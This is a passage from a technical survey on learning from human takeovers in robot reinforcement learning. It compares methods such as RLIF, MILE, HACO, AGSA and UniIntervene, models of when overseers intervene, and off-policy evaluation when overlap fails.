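Li and colleagues report that their human drivers usually rescued the car by slowing down, and that the trained agents drove slowly and gave way too often at junctions. The agents' average return was 349, compared with 387 for an ordinary reinforcement learner with about the same success rate.

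Defenders of pessimism can reply that testing an uncertain action can cause large losses. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that fast returns 1.5 and a 90 per cent chance that it returns −1. One trial then loses 1.8 on average, and the expected gain is 0.05 per visit, so it takes 36 visits to recover the loss. If a bad fast step wrecks the robot and returns −1,000, it takes about 18,000 visits. In the driving comparison, HACO had 30 crashes and other violations in training, while the ordinary learner had about 2,770 over a million steps.

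Peng, Mo and colleagues give a bound for this kind of safety. If the overseer lets an undesired action through with probability at most m, the human's own actions are undesired with probability at most e, and the human controls a share u of the steps, then the expected discounted number of undesired actions in training is at most

(m + e·u)/(1 − γ)

On the ledge, m is 0.06 and e is 0. But "undesired" means contrary to the human's intention, so an overcautious human satisfies the bound by blocking good actions. The bound also doesn't depend on the learning rule. HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression, which have no conservative objective, had 38 and 77 violations in Li and colleagues' experiment, so most of the protection came from the human driver. The GAINS ablation is better evidence that pessimism itself helps, since people supervised both versions.

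HACO's safety in training did not carry over to tests without a human either. Its agents had 0.79 violations per episode, compared with 0.73 for the ordinary learner and 0.16 for the human driver.

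## The rule by which overseers take over

An acceptance weight is 1/(1 − g), so a correction based on it can only be as good as the estimate of the gate g. Methods without weights also make assumptions about the gate. Sirius assumes that people react about two seconds late, PACT assumes that they step in after a visible loss of progress, and OHP-RL assumes that they are rejecting the latest proposal. These assumptions conflict, and most of the evidence on how people decide to take over dates from 2026.

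### Five ways to write the gate

The simplest model sets g to a constant c, estimated as the share of proposals that the human overrode. Every agent step then gets the same weight, so weighting affects the average the same way as deleting the human's steps.

A state-only gate g(s) lets the probability of a takeover vary with the state. The analyst can fit it with a logistic regression of the takeover flag on the recorded state. The weights then correct for overseers taking over more often in some states than in others, but they treat all the agent's proposed actions in a given state alike.

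Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, simulated overseers who compare two actions:

g(s,a) = β if Q_ref(s,a_h) > Q_ref(s,a) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a is the agent's proposal, a_h is what the human would do, and Q_ref is the value function the overseer uses to judge both. The tolerance δ sets how much worse the proposal may be than the human's action. With β = 0.95, the overseer misses 5 per cent of the bad proposals and interrupts 5 per cent of the acceptable ones. The experiments used a relative threshold, so a takeover became likely when the agent's action was worth less than 97 per cent of the human's.

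Fitting this gate to a real log is difficult. The analyst needs a_h even on steps where the human did nothing, and so has to model the human policy first. The analyst also needs Q_ref. If Q_ref comes from a critic trained on the same log, and that critic overestimates the value of the agent's mistakes, the takeovers that followed those mistakes will look like random errors.

Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, start from the fact that a person usually has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. The person can only compare their own action with what they expect the robot to do:

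P(takeover | s, a_h) = Φ(Q(s,a_h) − E_a~π̂[Q(s,a)] − c)

This is a probit model. The cumulative normal distribution Φ converts any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The policy π̂ is the human's mental model of the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Averaging over the actions the human might choose gives g(s).

Korkmaz and Bıyık avoid the need for a value function in the formula by assuming that the human chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). The difference between two Q-values then equals ln π_h(a_h|s) − ln π_h(a|s), so the formula needs only policies. They train one network for the human policy and another for the mental model. One loss compares the predicted takeovers with the recorded ones, and the other makes the recorded human actions more probable. The human-policy network then serves as the robot's new policy. Steps without a takeover also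 contribute to training, because they suggest that the expected action was good enough.

On the ledge, with c = 1, correct values and an accurate mental model, this gate produces a takeover on 51 per cent of visits. Once the agent always goes slow, the figure falls to 14 per cent. The model therefore accounts for takeovers becoming rarer as the agent improves. But the designer chooses c. A person who seldom takes over may be satisfied with the robot or may find the controls awkward, and it is impossible to tell which from the takeover flags alone.

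The fifth model, from Teegavarapu and colleagues, depends on recent progress:

g = p₁ if V*(s_t) − V*(s_(t−k)) < δ, and p₀ otherwise

V* is the value function of a well-trained reference policy, and k is the number of steps over which the overseer judges progress. They tried every k from 1 to 32 with thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted the recorded takeovers. They set the two probabilities from the takeover rates in the data. They used the same parameters for all participants and tasks.

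The models lead to very different corrections. This is what each gives when fitted to a thousand ledge visits at h = 0.9, where the unaided value is −0.2:

| Fitted gate | Weight of slow | Weight of fast | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant or state-only | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| Probit | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| Stalled progress | 2.17 | 2.17 | 0.74 |
| Value gap, one β | 1.06 | 16.7 | −0.57 |
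| Value gap, separate error rates | 1 | 10 | −0.2 |

All trips look the same until they reach the ledge, so the models in the first three rows assign both proposals the same takeover probability. Only the value-gap gate assigns them different probabilities, but with a single β it overcorrects. The overseer's decisions agree with the value-gap rule on 940 of the 1,000 visits, which gives β = 0.94, but all 60 exceptions are fast proposals that the overseer let through. Separate error rates for good and bad proposals correct this.

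The choice between these models therefore depends mainly on whether overseers take over in response to the particular action the agent proposes. If they cannot see that action, equal weights within a state are correct, and the steps left to the agent are a fair sample of what it would do in that state.

### RLIF: learning from the timing alone

RLIF relies on the takeover rule more than any other method does, although it never estimates that rule. It replaces the task reward with a reward of −1 for the step just before each takeover and 0 for every other step, and trains an ordinary off-policy critic on all the data, including the human's steps. The value of an action is then the negative of the expected discounted number of takeovers that follow it, so the agent learns to avoid takeovers.

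The human's actions don't have to be good, because the agent is not trained to copy them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitation would teach the car to brake hard at the last moment, while RLIF teaches it to stay out of such situations. But RLIF requires takeovers to be more likely after bad actions than after good ones.

On the ledge, the timing of the takeover determines which action is penalised. If the overseer lets a fast step begin and takes over just afterwards, the penalty falls on fast 90 per cent of the time. Fast is then worth −0.9 and slow 0, so the agent learns to go slow. But the overseer in the original example stops the fast proposal before the machine executes it, so the step before the takeover is the choice of the shortcut. That choice gets a value of −0.54, while fast and slow both stay at 0, so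 the agent learns to take the detour and never learns to go slow. RLIF therefore suits overseers who react after an action has begun. Even with them, it cannot rank the two routes once the agent goes slow, because neither then leads to takeovers.

Luo and colleagues also bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

V* − V^RLIF ≤ min(V* − V^ref, V* − V^h) + δε/(1 − γ)

V^ref is the value of the reference policy the overseer judges by, V^h is the value of the human's own policy, and ε measures how often the learned policy's actions differ from theirs. The corresponding bound for imitation contains only V* − V^h, so a person who judges well but acts badly can improve the guarantee for RLIF but not for imitation. The last term grows quickly on long tasks, and equals 2 when δ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and γ = 0.99.

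The proof requires β to exceed 0.5. It also assumes an overseer who steps in when the agent falls short of either the reference policy or the human's policy. The simulated overseer is less strict and compares the agent only with the human's action, so a weak human should have little reason to step in once the agent outperforms them. The theory also attributes a takeover to the action proposed at that moment, whereas the program attributes it to the previous one. This difference matters little when consecutive states are nearly identical, as in walking, but it changes the result on the ledge.

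### Weak helpers, random timing and poor judges

Luo and colleagues tested RLIF on a simulated robot hand that turns a pen and on two simulated walking robots. Trained programs of varying skill took the human's place. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert, and the pen scores are success rates.

| Task | Helper's skill | RLIF, value-based takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
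|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| One-legged hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| One-legged hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

The helper's skill hardly affected the two walking tasks when takeovers were value-based. RLIF lost most of its advantage with random takeovers. Averaged over three levels of skill in that setting, RLIF scored 35 on the pen and 67 on the walker, while HG-DAgger scored 38 and 67. RLIF stayed well ahead only on the hopper, where it scored 91 and HG-DAgger scored 51.

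It is surprising that random takeovers work, since their timing contains no information about the agent's actions. A likely explanation is the initial data. The replay buffer started with 10 to 50 trajectories from an expert dataset, with all rewards set to 0. Random takeovers add penalties to the agent's steps but never to these trajectories, so the critic may have learned to prefer actions that resemble the expert's. The tests with weak helpers therefore also included some expert data, although the imitation methods started with the same advantage.

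The random gate's takeover probability also varied from step to step. In the setting with 30 per cent human control, the program picked the start of the next takeover at random from the following ten steps. The chance of a takeover was therefore 1 in 10 on the first step and rose to certainty on the last if none had occurred before then. A model with a constant takeover probability would fit this log badly, but the error would do little harm because the timing was unrelated to the agent's actions.

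A further experiment varied the quality of the overseer's judgement on the walker:

| Helper's skill | Judgement from a 10% expert | From a 60% expert | From a 110% expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| Weakest | 34 | 67 | 103 |

A weak helper with good judgement about when to step in did better than a strong helper with poor judgement, though the strong helper's results varied widely between runs. This is the best evidence for RLIF's central claim that the timing of an intervention can matter more than the actions taken during it. It also shows how much the method depends on the rule for taking over.

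On a real arm, a person used a 3D mouse to supervise two tasks, and the robot started with five imperfect demonstrations of each. In 20 minutes, it learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and it succeeded in all 20 trials. It unfolded a cloth in 95 per cent of trials. Real takeovers therefore contained enough information for the robot to learn these tasks, though each attempt lasted at most five seconds.

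RLIF did less well in later comparisons. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn them within the 8,000 and 12,000 steps allowed. Zhang and colleagues found that it did poorly at inserting a USB plug. They suggest that the operators stepped in late or at the wrong moments because they could not see the plug well.

### What recordings of overseers show

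Korkmaz and Bıyık tested their probit gate with ten people who supervised a robot arm putting a block through a matching hole. Each person first watched three attempts to learn what the robot could do. The fitted gate predicted their takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds, and better than a rule that always predicts no takeover. This result supports the model more strongly than their simulations do, because the simulated overseers followed the same gate model that the method fitted.

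They acknowledge that the model considers only the current state, whereas a person may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues examined this directly by having eight people who already knew how to operate robots remotely each supervise HIL-SERL training on three simulated tasks. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and humans controlled the robot for about 40,000 of those steps. The researchers also trained a reference policy for each task to judge both the agent's actions and the human's.

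The value of the agent's action, relative to the best action in the same state, was almost the same whether or not a person took over. That contradicts the value-gap gate. But progress over the preceding steps was lower before takeovers for every participant and every task. The participants' role was to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which may explain part of this result.

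To assess the corrections, the researchers converted values into the expected number of steps to the goal. This number averaged 3.16 times as high after a human correction as after the reference policy's action in the same state. For ordinary demonstrations, the ratio was 1.91. The robot progressed more slowly than under the reference policy in 83 per cent of takeovers, and ended up further from the goal in 30 per cent. These results are evidence against MILE's assumption that people choose nearly optimal actions, and against methods that copy every correction.

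The researchers then tested three gate models on data they had not used for fitting. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that occurred, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted.

| Gate model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Value gap | 0.114 | 0.449 |
| Stalled progress | 0.175 | 0.606 |

Stalled progress was the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predicted takeovers did not happen. Judging from the figures, the model marked about 29 per cent of steps as stalled, and people took over on 17.5 per cent of those and 4.6 per cent of the rest. The corresponding acceptance weights are 1.21 and 1.05, so the correction for a single step is small, but errors multiply over many steps. If the true takeover rate over a stretch of 50 steps is 6 per cent and the analyst uses 4.6, the weight for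 the whole stretch is about half what it should be.

The same model was much better suited to comparing training methods in simulation. Four people supervised training with six learning methods on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the methods by final success. Simulated overseers that followed the stalled-progress gate produced the same ranking, but those with random or value-gap timing did not. Value-gap timing, for example, made HG-DAgger look better than it should have. A gate model can therefore be accurate enough for this comparison but too inaccurate for importance weights.

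Zhang and colleagues measured how consistently people choose when to step in. They collected 100 videos of failed robot attempts from 52 tasks, and two operators watched each video five times, marking when they would take over. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. The second operator's marks differed by 20 to 50 frames in 39 per cent of cases, and the longest differences exceeded three seconds. Because the videos never changed, no function of what was on the screen could have predicted these marks exactly.

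Watching a video differs from supervising a robot, however, because the operators had no controls in their hands and, after the first viewing, knew how each attempt would end. Every video also showed a failure, so the test gives no information about unnecessary takeovers. Zhang and colleagues write the gate as a probability that depends on the whole interaction history, and they don't estimate the distribution of delays.

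### What a late takeover does to the correction

Suppose the overseer on the ledge reacts one step late. In a thousand visits, the agent goes fast 600 times, and each time the robot begins to wobble. The overseer takes over 540 times and still secures the full return of 1. The other 60 visits end with a return of −1. The overseer never intervenes after a slow step.

Storing the executed action no longer keeps the estimate correct, because the agent both proposed and executed the fast step. The fast step's average logged return is (540 − 60)/600 = 0.8, the same error that storing only the proposal caused when the overseer acted in time.

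A state-only gate can correct this if the recorded state includes the wobble. The fitted takeover probability is then 0.9 for a wobbling robot and 0 for a steady one. Weighting the trips without a takeover by 10 if the robot wobbled and 1 if it was steady gives the correct estimate of −0.2. If the log contains only the robot's position, the fitted probability is 0.54 for every trip. The 400 slow trips and 60 fast ones then get equal weights, and the estimate is 0.74, the same as if the analyst had deleted the trips with takeovers.

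Adding the previous action to the gate model restores −0.2. Real delays require a longer memory, since a three-second delay at ten steps per second spans 30 steps. Even ten steps with two possible actions each allow 1,024 histories, far too many to estimate a takeover rate for each. The analyst therefore has to summarise the history, for instance by progress over the last k steps. Any influence on the overseer that the summary omits can bias the weights.

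A delay between a mistake and the takeover it causes harms RLIF less than it harms the weights. With γ = 0.99, a mistake made 30 steps before the takeover still receives 0.74 of the penalty, so the agent can learn to avoid it. The harmless actions in between are penalized slightly more than the mistake, and irregular delays make the critic's targets noisier, so RLIF needs more data. But if only bad actions lead to takeovers, delay alone does not make good actions look worse than bad ones.

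Inconsistent timing can even help an analyst who uses weights. If an overseer sometimes steps in after one second and sometimes after three, the log records what the agent does during the extra two seconds. An overseer who always stepped in after one second would never provide those steps. They are useful for a correction only if the timing varies for reasons unrelated to hidden signs of danger, such as fatigue or distraction. The condition fails if, for example, the overseer steps in sooner after glimpsing ice that the robot's cameras missed.

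### Handing the gate to a machine

Engineers can avoid estimating a person's gate by letting a program decide when the person takes over. In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan train a second agent to make this decision. Their system, AGSA, estimates the long-term value of requesting help in a state, Q_g(s,1), and of leaving the learner in control, Q_g(s,0). It requests help when Q_g(s,1) is higher.

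After each request, the person takes control for four steps, then says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch went better than their previous one. The program trains the gate on both answers. The learner gets a reward of −1 on the step before a takeover, as in RLIF, but doesn't train on the human's steps.

The researchers compared AGSA and RLIF in a driving simulator, adding random delays and bursts of speed to imitate remote control. People supervised 7,900 of 20,000 steps with AGSA but had to watch all 20,000 with RLIF. The trained cars completed 40 per cent of test drives with AGSA and 19 per cent with RLIF. On a five-point scale, participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 for AGSA and 4.7 for RLIF. The AGSA cars had more safety violations per test drive, 5.8 compared with 3.9, though they may also have driven further.

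Xue and colleagues prove that the human and the learner together achieve a return at least as high as that of the better of the two, minus 2ε_r/(1 − γ)², where ε_r is the largest error of the reward model trained on people's comparisons. At γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is 20,000 times this error. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns cannot exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing unless the error is below 0.005.

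Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene*, also let a program supply the corrections. Their gate measures stalled progress by a risk score:

R_t = (1 − V_t) Σ_i γ_r^i [ε − (V_(t−i) − V_(t−i−1))]

V_t is the estimated progress towards success, from 0 to 1, and ε is the gain the designers expect at each step. The sum adds up the recent shortfalls, with older ones counting less. The factor in front gives more weight to stalls near the start, so the same shortfall counts nine times as much at V = 0.1 as at V = 0.9. When a predicted version of this score passes a fixed threshold, the program looks up a similar situation in a memory of past interventions and steers the robot towards a good state that followed that situation.

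Across five real-robot tasks, adding UniIntervene to HIL-SERL reduced the share of steps under human control from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. Success rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but with only 20 test episodes per task, chance could explain that difference. On two of the tasks, removing the summary of past progress from the risk score raised human control from 11.1 to 16.9 per cent of steps and lowered success from 95 to 85 per cent, which supports the use of recent history.

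Knowing the gate's rule exactly does not guarantee usable weights. Both systems use hard thresholds, so in a state where the gate triggers a takeover, 1 − g is zero, the machine never executes the agent's action, and the weight for that action is undefined. To make weighting possible, the gate would have to decide partly at random, and the program would have to store the probability it used each time. Neither paper describes doing this.

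An important advantage of such a gate over a human one is that it could depend only on information the program has and can record. Ice that the sensors miss, for example, could not influence its decisions. The advantage is lost once people can also take over on their own initiative, as they still did in the UniIntervene experiments.

The price of randomness is that some bad actions get through. If a program on the ledge lets a fixed share of the fast proposals pass and never overrides slow ones, the trade-off is:

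| Fast proposals let through | Return lost per visit | Standard error after 1,000 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.012 | 0.25 |

Losses of this size are acceptable on the ledge. If a fast step could injure someone, engineers would have to restrict the randomness to mistakes that do little harm or to a simulator.

Machine-run gates have other drawbacks. UniIntervene requires a value function trained beforehand on successes and failures, and Deng and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated one can trigger the recovery too early or too late. UniIntervene's memory also helps less with previously unseen failures. AGSA requires people to provide judgements as well as control, and its results depended on the length of each takeover. The average score on the hopper fell from 94 to 31 when takeovers lasted ten steps instead of four. People who no longer watch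 continuously may also need time to understand the situation when the program requests help. Participants in the driving study could pause the simulator, an option drivers on a road do not have.

### Data that would settle the question

An experiment could distinguish the value-gap gate from the stalled-progress gate by varying the proposed action and the recent history separately. A simulator can return to the same state as often as necessary, so researchers could show people different actions after the same history, and the same action after different histories. Takeovers should depend on the action if overseers follow the value-gap gate, and on the history if they follow the stalled-progress gate. Participants would need real controls, neutral instructions about when to step in, and a mix of attempts that would have succeeded and attempts that would have failed.

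The amount of data needed depends on how close the takeover rates are. A few hundred independent decisions are enough to distinguish rates of 17.5 and 4.6 per cent. Distinguishing 6 from 4.6 per cent takes about 4,000 decisions of each kind, and confusing these two rates is the error that halved the weight over 50 steps. Neighbouring steps in a trajectory are far from independent, so a real study would need many more.

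The log would have to contain the exact time of each takeover and everything the overseer could see, as well as the proposals and their probabilities. Researchers could then use each gate model to estimate the agent's unaided value and compare the estimates with results from trials in which nobody can take over. Neither Korkmaz and Bıyık nor Teegavarapu and colleagues made this comparison. Both teams scored their gates on predicting takeovers, and Teegavarapu and colleagues also scored theirs on ranking training methods.

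## Actions that takeovers remove from the data

An analyst cannot recover the outcomes of actions that the overseer never allows, even with a perfect model of when takeovers happen. If the overseer prevents every mistake, the log contains no evidence of what those mistakes would have led to. The analyst then has to add an assumption, collect different data or ask a different question.

### The overlap condition

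Formally, overlap between the agent policy π and the mixed behaviour policy b requires that, in every state s the agent could reach alone,

π(a|s) > 0 implies b(a|s) > 0

Under the mixture formula, an action the agent might propose violates this condition if the overseer always stops it (g(s,a) = 1) and never chooses it while in control. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) calls such actions unsupported and names safety rules as a common cause, such as clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients.

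The gaps in a takeover log occur where the overseer considers the agent most dangerous, so they are not random, and the log lacks the outcomes that matter most when deciding whether to remove the overseer. A missing action can also remove from the data everything that would have followed it. For example, if a robot wobbles only after a fast step, a log without fast steps contains no wobbling.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in courts. When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can observe whether the defendant would have returned to court, an outcome that a risk model should predict. A model trained on released defendants learns the risk among people a judge was willing to release.

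### The ledge with a perfect overseer

At h = 1, the overseer stops every fast step, and a thousand visits to the ledge produce a thousand slow steps that return 1. The agent would go slow with probability 0.4, so each step has an importance weight of 0.4/1 = 0.4. The usual estimators give very different answers:

| Estimator | Value of the ledge | Implied return of fast |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the log | 1.0 | 1 |
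| Ordinary importance sampling | 0.4 | 0 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 1.0 | 1 |
| Doubly robust, if a model predicts 0.94 for fast | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Truth | −0.2 | −1 |

Ordinary importance sampling leaves out the fast steps, which in effect gives them a return of 0. The estimate therefore depends on where zero is on the return scale. If the designer added 1 to every return, the estimate would be 0.8, or −0.2 on the original scale, which happens to be correct. The self-normalised form assumes that the missing steps return as much as the logged ones. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's predictions and uses weights to correct the model's errors on logged actions. Because no fast steps were logged here, it cannot correct the prediction for fast.

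All the logged returns and weights are identical, so the first three estimates have a standard error of zero, but the average weight does show the problem. It should be close to 1 in a large log but is 0.4, and the shortfall of 0.6 is the agent's probability of choosing an unsupported action. Self-normalisation removes this shortfall from the estimate because it divides by the sum of the weights.

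Q-learning does no better if it learns from executed actions, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises for systems with a safety module, because its estimate for fast never changes. If that estimate starts at 2, the agent always proposes fast, the overseer always stops it, and the shortcut's estimate also rises to 2. If it starts at 0, the agent learns to go slow, but would do so even if fast were the better action. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee excludes this case because it requires the takeover probability to stay below one throughout learning.

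### Missing and nearly missing actions

A million visits of the same kind at h = 1 would confirm that slow returns 1 but leave the return of fast as uncertain as before. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski, 1992) distinguishes such identification problems, which remain even with unlimited data, from statistical problems, which shrink as the sample grows.

If the overseer instead misses one fast proposal in a thousand, fast has a probability of 0.0006 in the log and a weight of 1,000. About 55 per cent of thousand-visit logs contain no fast step and give an estimate of 0.4. Another 33 per cent contain one and give −0.6, and most of the rest contain two and give −1.6. The estimates average −0.2, but no single log of this size gives an estimate close to that average. A million visits would contain about 600 fast steps and usually put the estimate within 0.05 of the truth.

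A short log is not enough to tell which of these two cases applies. Even if the overseer stopped all 600 fast proposals, the true share let through could be as high as 0.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) call the two cases structural and practical violations. They treat both alike because in both the estimate comes mostly from a model.

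Actions that are nearly missing from the data become much more common in long tasks. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, considers a trial that randomises a yes-or-no treatment at ten points in time. The trial would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99 per cent chance of including every treatment sequence, even though no sequence is ruled out.

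### Worst-case bounds

If returns have known limits, the analyst can calculate the best and worst values that fit the log. Manski derives such bounds for any data with missing outcomes. Let m be the agent's probability of choosing an unsupported action, and K₀ and K₁ the lowest and highest possible returns. For a single decision, the agent's unaided value lies between

Σ π(a|s) G(a) + m·K₀ and Σ π(a|s) G(a) + m·K₁

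where the sums cover only the supported actions and G(a) is the average return of action a. With returns between −1 and 1, the ledge's value lies between 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 and 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The width, m(K₁ − K₀) = 1.2, does not depend on the size of the log.

The detour's 0.6 falls inside this range, so the log is not enough to determine which route is better. The bounds become useful as the agent improves. If it proposes slow with probability p, the lower bound is 2p − 1, which exceeds 0.6 once p is above 0.8. The shortcut is then better even if every missing step would have returned −1.

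This caution is appropriate when the missing actions are harmful, and the ledge's true value equals the lower bound. But K₀ is hard to choose. If a fast step could wreck the robot and return −1,000, the lower bound for the present agent is −599.6. The agent would have to propose fast on fewer than one visit in 2,500 for the bounds to favour the shortcut. Manski also shows that the median is easier to bound than the mean, but the median is a poor measure here because an agent that goes fast on 30 per cent of visits has a median return of 1 however bad the crashes are.

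The bounds are wider for long tasks. Suppose a trip crosses three ledges and the analyst knows only that its total return lies between −3 and 3. Only 6.4 per cent of the agent's unaided trips would contain no fast step, so the bounds are −2.6 and 3. If the analyst also knows that each ledge's return depends only on the step taken there, they can bound the ledges separately and add the results, which gives −0.6 and 3.

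*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for software agents whose actions pass through a safety gate. Engineers cannot use a strict gate's log to determine how a looser gate would perform unless the log contains similar cases, they rerun the agent from saved states, or they accept bounds on the looser gate's performance. The paper therefore recommends collecting logs under the most permissive gate that is still safe and using those logs to assess stricter gates. Removing the overseer is equivalent to using the loosest gate, so a log of close supervision is a poor starting point for assessing an agent without an overseer.

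### Bounds from smoothness

The bounds narrow if similar states give similar results. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2024) assumes that the expected outcome of an action changes by at most L for each unit of distance between states. Each state where the action appears in the log then bounds its expected outcome in states where it does not.

Suppose the overseer allows fast steps on ledges at least 1 metre wide, and fast returns 0.5 on a 1-metre ledge. The ledge in question is 0.6 metres wide, so fast returns there can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.4L:

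| L per metre | Return of fast on the narrow ledge | Value of the narrow ledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.46 to 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.3 to 1 | 0.22 to 1 |
| 4 | −1 to 1 | −0.2 to 1 |

The range contains the true return of −1 only at L = 4, where the bounds are as wide as before. The two smaller values of L give narrower ranges that exclude it.

Khan and colleagues tested the method on data from Yahoo's front page, where the site had chosen featured articles at random. They simulated a more selective policy by keeping 10,086 visits in which users who seemed unlikely to click saw only articles expected to do well. They used these visits to evaluate policies that would also show other articles to some of those users. Overlap failed for 4.3 to 16.8 per cent of visits. At L = 1, the smoothness bounds were 73.5 to 91.5 per cent narrower than the worst-case bounds. A prediction model on its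 own overestimated the reference value from the full random data.

The log can show that L is too small, but not that it is large enough. In a second experiment on a standard classification dataset, bounds with L = 2 contained the true value in 86 per cent of trials with 5,000 data points but in only 9.5 per cent with 10,000. With more data, the fitted model usually changed faster than L = 2 allows, which left the bounds undefined. This check works only where the action appears in the log because, as Manski points out, no data can reveal errors in extrapolation beyond that region.

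Khan and colleagues recommend working backwards from the decision to the value of L it requires. The shortcut beats the detour only if the fast action returns more than 1/3 on the narrow ledge, and the method guarantees this only if L is below about 0.42 per metre. An engineer can then judge whether an L below that limit is plausible.

For harmful actions it often isn't. The overseer sets the limit at 1 metre because they expect fast steps to become dangerous below it, so the return may drop sharply just where the data end. The Yahoo test avoided this problem because the missing articles were merely less popular.

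Khan and colleagues compare the same action across states, which fails if the overseer stops fast steps in every state. Koo and colleagues also compare similar actions, which suits a robot arm with continuous movements. They study policies that modify an existing treatment, such as cutting everyone's pesticide exposure by 20 per cent. When a modified treatment falls outside the well-supported region, they compare it with a nearby point inside. The simplest version uses the nearest point, and the outcomes at the two points can then differ by at most L times the distance between them.

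In simulations, the method's confidence intervals contained the true value at least as often as intended, while intervals that assumed overlap did so too rarely. In a study of pesticides and high blood pressure in pregnancy, some mixtures seemed protective until the researchers allowed outcomes to vary modestly outside the supported region. Researchers could apply the same method to a takeover log to study steps slightly faster than the overseer allows, but its smoothness assumption fails when a wheel slips off an edge, however small the difference in speed.

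### Changing the question

Another option is to evaluate a policy that the log can support. Kennedy multiplies the odds of a treatment by a factor δ instead of imposing the treatment on everyone. Applied to fast steps, which have probability b in the log, this gives a new probability of

q = δb/(δb + 1 − b)

At h = 0.9, b is 0.06. Doubling the odds of fast raises its probability to 0.113 and lowers the ledge's value from 0.88 to 0.77. These values would result if the overseer let through about 19 per cent of fast proposals instead of 10, so the calculation is useful for a team that plans to reduce supervision gradually.

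At h = 1, b is 0, so q is 0 for every δ and the ledge's value stays at 1.0. The value stays constant because the calculation leaves out the missing action, but an analyst could easily take it as proof that looser supervision would do no harm. Kennedy's method does not need the overlap condition because it never changes a probability of 0 or 1.

The same property is more helpful for learning a policy. Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023), in *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, let δ vary with the situation and choose the values that give the highest return. Their policy never takes an action that has zero probability in the data. On the ledge at h = 1, it always goes slow and gets a return of 1, so the return for going fast isn't needed. Conservative penalties also discourage such actions, but this method excludes them entirely, as long as the program correctly identifies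 which actions have zero probability.

If the missing actions are harmful, this restriction is a good way to build the next agent, but it does not evaluate the present one, which still proposes fast 60 per cent of the time. Koo and colleagues describe such changes of target as moving the goalposts, and keep the original policy for that reason. The restriction also preserves the overseer's mistakes.

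### Letting some actions through at random

Randomisation restores overlap by letting a known share of the missing actions happen. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulated benchmark for debt collection, shows what a partly random gate should record. In states where exploration is allowed, its logging policy chooses at random among 44 combinations of contact channel and discount for a share ε of decisions. The log flags these decisions, and each combination has a known probability of ε/44.

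The randomisation has to apply to the actions that would otherwise be missing. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) describes an algorithm that sometimes requests help at random when its score suggests that no help is needed. Making more of these requests gives better control over how often the agent goes without help it needed, but it also means more calls. Adding requests for help is the safe direction, but it does not supply the actions missing from a takeover log. For example, interrupting more of the slow steps on the ledge gives no information about fast ones.

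Randomising only where mistakes are harmless can still settle the choice of route. Suppose half of the visits take place with a net below the ledge, which prevents damage but leaves the recorded return of a fall at −1. A program lets through 10 per cent of fast proposals there, so a thousand visits supply about 30 fast steps. They show that fast returns −1 above the net. For the visits without a net, the worst-case bounds still apply, and the ledge's value lies between

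0.4 − 0.3 − 0.3 = −0.2 and 0.4 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.4

The upper bound is below 0.6, so the detour is the better route for the current agent. Showing this did not require allowing a fast step without the net. But the range for the unaided value remains wide, and it would be wider if a fall without the net could return less than −1.

Differences between overseers can produce some of the same variation without planned randomisation. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies data in which several people decide which outcomes become visible. If one overseer stops every fast step, another stops 90 per cent of them, and each supervises 500 visits, the combined log contains about 30 fast steps. Weighting each of these by 20 gives an estimate of −0.2. This method requires the two overseers to work under comparable conditions, and it fails for the most dangerous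 actions because every competent overseer will stop them.

### Simulators and learned models

In a simulator, the agent can take the action that a takeover prevented without hurting anyone. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo simulates what would have happened in the seconds after a safety driver took over, to see whether the car would have crashed. The simulation starts from the recorded behaviour of the car and everyone around it, which makes it more realistic than an invented scene.

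A learned model is much weaker evidence if it is trained on the same log, because the log contains only slow steps and the model's prediction for fast is again a guess. A physical simulator can add information from outside the log, such as the robot's weight and the friction of the path. It doesn't have to be very precise to rank the routes. If it predicts −1 for fast, the detour remains the better choice even if the true return is up to 1.3 higher.

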